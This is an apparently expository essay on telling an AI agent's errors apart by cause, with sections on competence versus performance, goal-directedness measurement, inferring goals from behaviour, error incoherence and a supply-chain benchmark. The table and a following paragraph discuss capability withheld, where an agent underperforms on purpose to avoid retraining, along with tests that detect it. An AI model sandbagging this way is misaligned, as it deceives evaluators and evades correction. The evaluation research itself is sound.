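Suppose an agent in the corridor has read the rules, starts in cell 2 without the key, and moves right. The regret is 2 whether the agent misread the map, miscalculated, or had a different goal, such as seeing the door. But we need to know the cause to predict the agent's next mistake or judge what it can do.

### Six explanations of one wrong move

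The table gives six possible causes of the move and a test for each.

| Explanation | In the corridor | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread state | The agent thinks it already has the key | Restate the true position just before the choice, without allowing more reasoning | It moves left |
| Too little computation | It hasn't worked out that the door will stay shut | Allow more reasoning, or state what each move leads to | It moves left, though restating the position didn't help |
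| Different goal | It wants to be near the door | State the value of each move, then relocate the door | It still follows the door |
| Judgment not acted on | It concludes that left is best and moves right | Record its judgment and its move in the same run, many times | The two often conflict, and it lets the move stand |
| Execution slip | It means to move left but outputs the wrong word | Repeat the choice, and let a program carry out the stated decision | Errors are rare and scattered, and disappear when the program acts |
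| Capability withheld | It could find the best move but benefits from a low score | Change what follows from a high score, leaving the task alone | It moves left once a high score costs it nothing |

The tests can interfere with one another. An agent given more time to reason may also reread the description and correct a misreading, so the experimenter should restate the position before giving it more time. To tell whether the agent slipped or failed to act on its own judgment, the experimenter can offer to let it take its move back. Language models often change their answers when someone suggests they are wrong, so the experimenter should make the same offer after correct moves.

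Withholding capability is a special case of having a different goal. For example, an agent might do badly on purpose if it expected a high score to lead to retraining. A score far below chance would be suspicious, because an agent usually needs some knowledge of the right answer to avoid it so reliably. However, applying a rule backwards would have the same effect. An agent may also leave capability unused without intending to. When Zhou and Ackerman added a line to the prompt urging the models to try hard, the models' written work improved markedly, perhaps only because the ordinary prompt hadn't asked for that much effort.

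### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because they know the past tense of "swim". If they can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, they lack competence in that language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

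Psychologists face this problem with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at a supported one. They apparently expect objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one with American Sign Language instead. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

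Firestone describes experiments that removed similar obstacles from comparisons between people and image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers required such changes to fool classifiers that received the picture through a model of the human retina, the altered pictures also misled people who saw them briefly. In another study, classifiers labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to do the same agreed with them more often than chance would predict. People and classifiers still differed in one respect after this kind of check. Classifiers of a standard design could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance in telling whether the shapes were the same.

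A success is usually stronger evidence about an agent's competence than a failure, because the agent must get every step right to succeed but can fail by getting one wrong. Suppose an agent with the relevant competence solves a problem 60% of the time, and one without it solves the problem by luck 1% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the agent is competent by 60. A failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. Ten independent failures would cut the odds by a factor of about 8,600, so repeated failure can be strong evidence too. But if all ten problems used the same confusing format, the failures wouldn't be independent, and the tenth would add little evidence to the first.

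The asymmetry also depends on ruling out shortcuts. If the answer is in the training data, an agent without the competence may succeed as often as one with it, so success is not evidence of competence.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and compare machines with an idealized person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might see the models' pursuit of the big prize in Foster's lopsided matching pennies as a failure peculiar to machines, even though people did the same.

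### How much of its capability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difference between what an agent can do and what it does. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (agent's return − random return) / (return from full use of its capabilities − random return),

where each return is an average over many runs. If random play earns 10, full use of the agent's capabilities would earn 18, and the agent earns 16, its score is (16 − 10)/(18 − 10) = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the agent used everything it had, even if it did the task badly.

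It is hard to measure how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one separately, and simulated an agent that combined those abilities and used them fully. Their Cognitive Effort task gave the model the heights of three, four or five blocks and asked it to build two towers, with the shorter one as tall as possible. The researchers measured how many arrangements the model could list when repeatedly asked for another, how accurately it could calculate their heights, and how well it could pick the best one from a list.

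The five blocks of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 cm from earlier can be split into two non-empty towers in 15 ways. The shorter tower averages 10 cm across these arrangements and can reach 15 cm. Suppose an agent's shorter tower averages 13 cm. If the agent can list every arrangement and compare them without error, its score is (13 − 10)/(15 − 10) = 0.6, so it is wasting some of its ability. If it can think of only three arrangements, chosen at random, the best of them will average about 12.9 cm, so its score is about 1 and it is doing about as well as it can.

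Three other tasks required more of the model. In Information Gathering, it had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, but could learn the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements. A single reading of a 10 cm block had a standard deviation of 1 cm, and averaging four readings halved it. In Plan and Execute, the model knew the heights but had to build the two towers step by step, while the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third task combined measuring, planning and building.

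The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Several made full use of their capabilities on the Cognitive Effort task, where every height was given. The prompt for that task stated that finding the answer effectively required checking every arrangement, because without this statement the models did not reliably look beyond their first guess.

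No model scored 1 for goal-directedness on Information Gathering or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers in isolation but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

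Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers from the single readings. Long contexts didn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when the models had to organize the work themselves.

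Everitt and colleagues also tested whether encouragement helps Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its measured abilities allowed.

The researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so the scores don't cover the kind of model that now leads most benchmarks. The scores can also be interpreted in more than one way. A model that measures each block once may be saving effort, as its training may have taught it to do, or it may lack the skill, rather than the motivation, to divide its attention between parts of a task. If an agent hid the same ability in both the subtasks and the full task, the simulation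 would treat that ability as missing. In the first example, full use of its abilities would then appear to earn 16, and the agent would score a perfect 1.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

The goal-directedness score takes the goal from the prompt. An observer who has only the agent's behaviour must infer both its goal and how well it pursues that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine both. The paper describes an agent as a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

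Suppose an agent can move left or right and always moves right.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Takes the best action | Moves right |
| Left | Takes the worst action | Moves right |
| Anything | Always moves right | Moves right |

The last row contains the proof. For any policy and any goal, there is a planner that ignores the goal and outputs the policy. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

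Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so an agent that perfectly pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one that perfectly fails at the opposite goal. The explanation we would find most believable, a sensible goal pursued with particular human biases, is probably longer than either because it has to specify the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it.

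Their poker example shows that an observer could also use the procedure behind a choice. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he had it. She calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half. Even then, we would have to know that we had interpreted the parts of the procedure correctly.

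Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge one another's goals must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. When judging a machine, it is useful to assume that it gets very easy choices right. Suppose someone tells the agent in the corridor that moving left leads to a total of 6 points and moving right to 4. If the agent wants points and can compare two small numbers, it will move left. If it still moves right, it probably wants something else. It also helps to assume that the agent's goal stays the same when only the layout changes, because the experimenter can then move the key or the door and see what the agent follows.

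Developers also know what they rewarded in training, which is more than we usually know about a person. That knowledge is useful but inconclusive evidence, as the pointless trips to fetch a key in Arghal and colleagues' mazes show.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Repeating a choice provides some further evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

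error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

In a simple case, an agent can move left, which is correct and counts as 0, or right, which counts as 1. An agent that moves right in 20 of 100 runs has an average of 0.2 and a mean squared error of 0.2. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.16, and its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. An agent that moves right in 90 of 100 runs has an error-incoherence of only 0.1.

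Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each science question, general-knowledge question, programming task or question about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

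Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the Trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In these models, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks would probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

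RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while an extremely capable one whose few remaining errors are random counts as incoherent. The corridor supports this objection. With two options, error-incoherence equals 1 minus the error rate, so an agent that improves on a given choice becomes more "incoherent". RobertM also pointed out that a small model may have a large bias because it lacks ability rather than because it has a wrong goal.

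In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications. They revised the accompanying blog post but defended the measurements. They argued that an agent secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

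Even the effect of reasoning length may come from the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, which would make longer attempts scatter more widely. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that scattered errors can arise because the agent has lost track of information, never looked for it, or has badly calibrated values. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, much like the first test in the table above. It predicts that this would fix many of the failures but reports no experiment.

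Neither consistent errors nor scattered choices identify a cause by themselves. The Nim program of Zhou and Riis consistently preferred a losing move although its training had rewarded only winning, so a consistent error doesn't prove a different goal. Scattered choices don't prove that an agent has no goal either, since a good player of matching pennies varies its choices deliberately. They are more informative about competence. An agent that finds the best action in 80 runs out of 100, when guessing would find it in 50, must have some of the relevant ability, and its errors come from not using that ability reliably.

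### A reference policy with the agent's own information

When an agent lacks full information, regret also penalizes it for what it didn't know, as it did the walker who carried an umbrella on a day that stayed dry. It is fairer to compare the agent with a policy that has only the same information.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) built such a comparison for a simulated electronics importer. Each week for 26 weeks, a language model decided how much stock to order and by what route. It couldn't directly see six conditions that affected its costs, such as congestion at the port or the health of a supplier, and had to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Shipping a unit by sea usually cost $4 and took three weeks, flying one in cost $15, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

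The reference policy received the same reports. It used them to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulated about 200 possible futures, and took the cheapest of a small set of actions. At the other end of the scale was a simple rule that topped up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignored the warning signs. The score has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' measure:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

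In one episode the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169 = 0.26. The researchers ran each of four models on 50 episodes and used another language model to check whether the four models' written explanations named the hidden problems.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
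|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |

The models detected problems about equally well, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the simple rule in more than half the episodes but still had a negative average because its bad episodes were very expensive. In one, it responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the episode above. It correctly reported that the port was congested, but treated the goods stuck there as if they would soon arrive, stopped ordering by sea, and ran out of stock for four weeks.

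Deb and Krishnan go a little too far in concluding that the failures lie mainly in acting on beliefs, not in forming them. The reference policy had the exact probability that each problem would start, continue or end, while the models had only a verbal description. A model could correctly identify the congestion and still be wrong about how long it would last. Claude's mistake about the stuck goods was arguably a false belief too. The comparison does show that the models' losses didn't come mainly from failing to notice that something was wrong.

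### Local failures and general competence

Firestone mentions machines that could solve college-level mathematics problems but failed to add 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The contrast is now far greater. AI systems have found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and disproved the exponential time hypothesis, yet language models made mistakes in small grids and simple games in many of the experiments in the preceding sections.

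A failure is evidence only against the system that made it. GPT-OSS-20B's wrong turns in a maze are weak evidence about the much stronger systems that solve open problems. When researchers have tested recent models on comparable tasks, the failures have sometimes almost disappeared, as with GPT-6 Astra in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games.

Simple mistakes, however many, don't show that a system can't reason at all if the same system has correctly proved a new result. A proof that nobody had found before can't have come from memory, and luck is an implausible explanation for a long chain of exact steps. The system must be capable of that kind of reasoning under the conditions in which it worked. If it then fails to add seven ones, more likely explanations are an unfamiliar format, a slip or too little computation spent on a question that looked easy.

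A correct proof is weak evidence that the system that produced it is reliable, because mathematicians can check proofs and discard the bad ones. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The same success rate would be useless in an agent that manages a warehouse, where each order takes effect when the agent places it. Solving open problems therefore doesn't show that a system will choose well the first time, and local failures are directly relevant to whether it will.

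How much a local failure matters also depends on whether it recurs and whether anyone can provoke it. A random slip that occurs once in 10,000 decisions does little harm, but an otherwise strong agent with a weakness like KataGo's with ring-shaped groups can lose game after game once opponents know about it.
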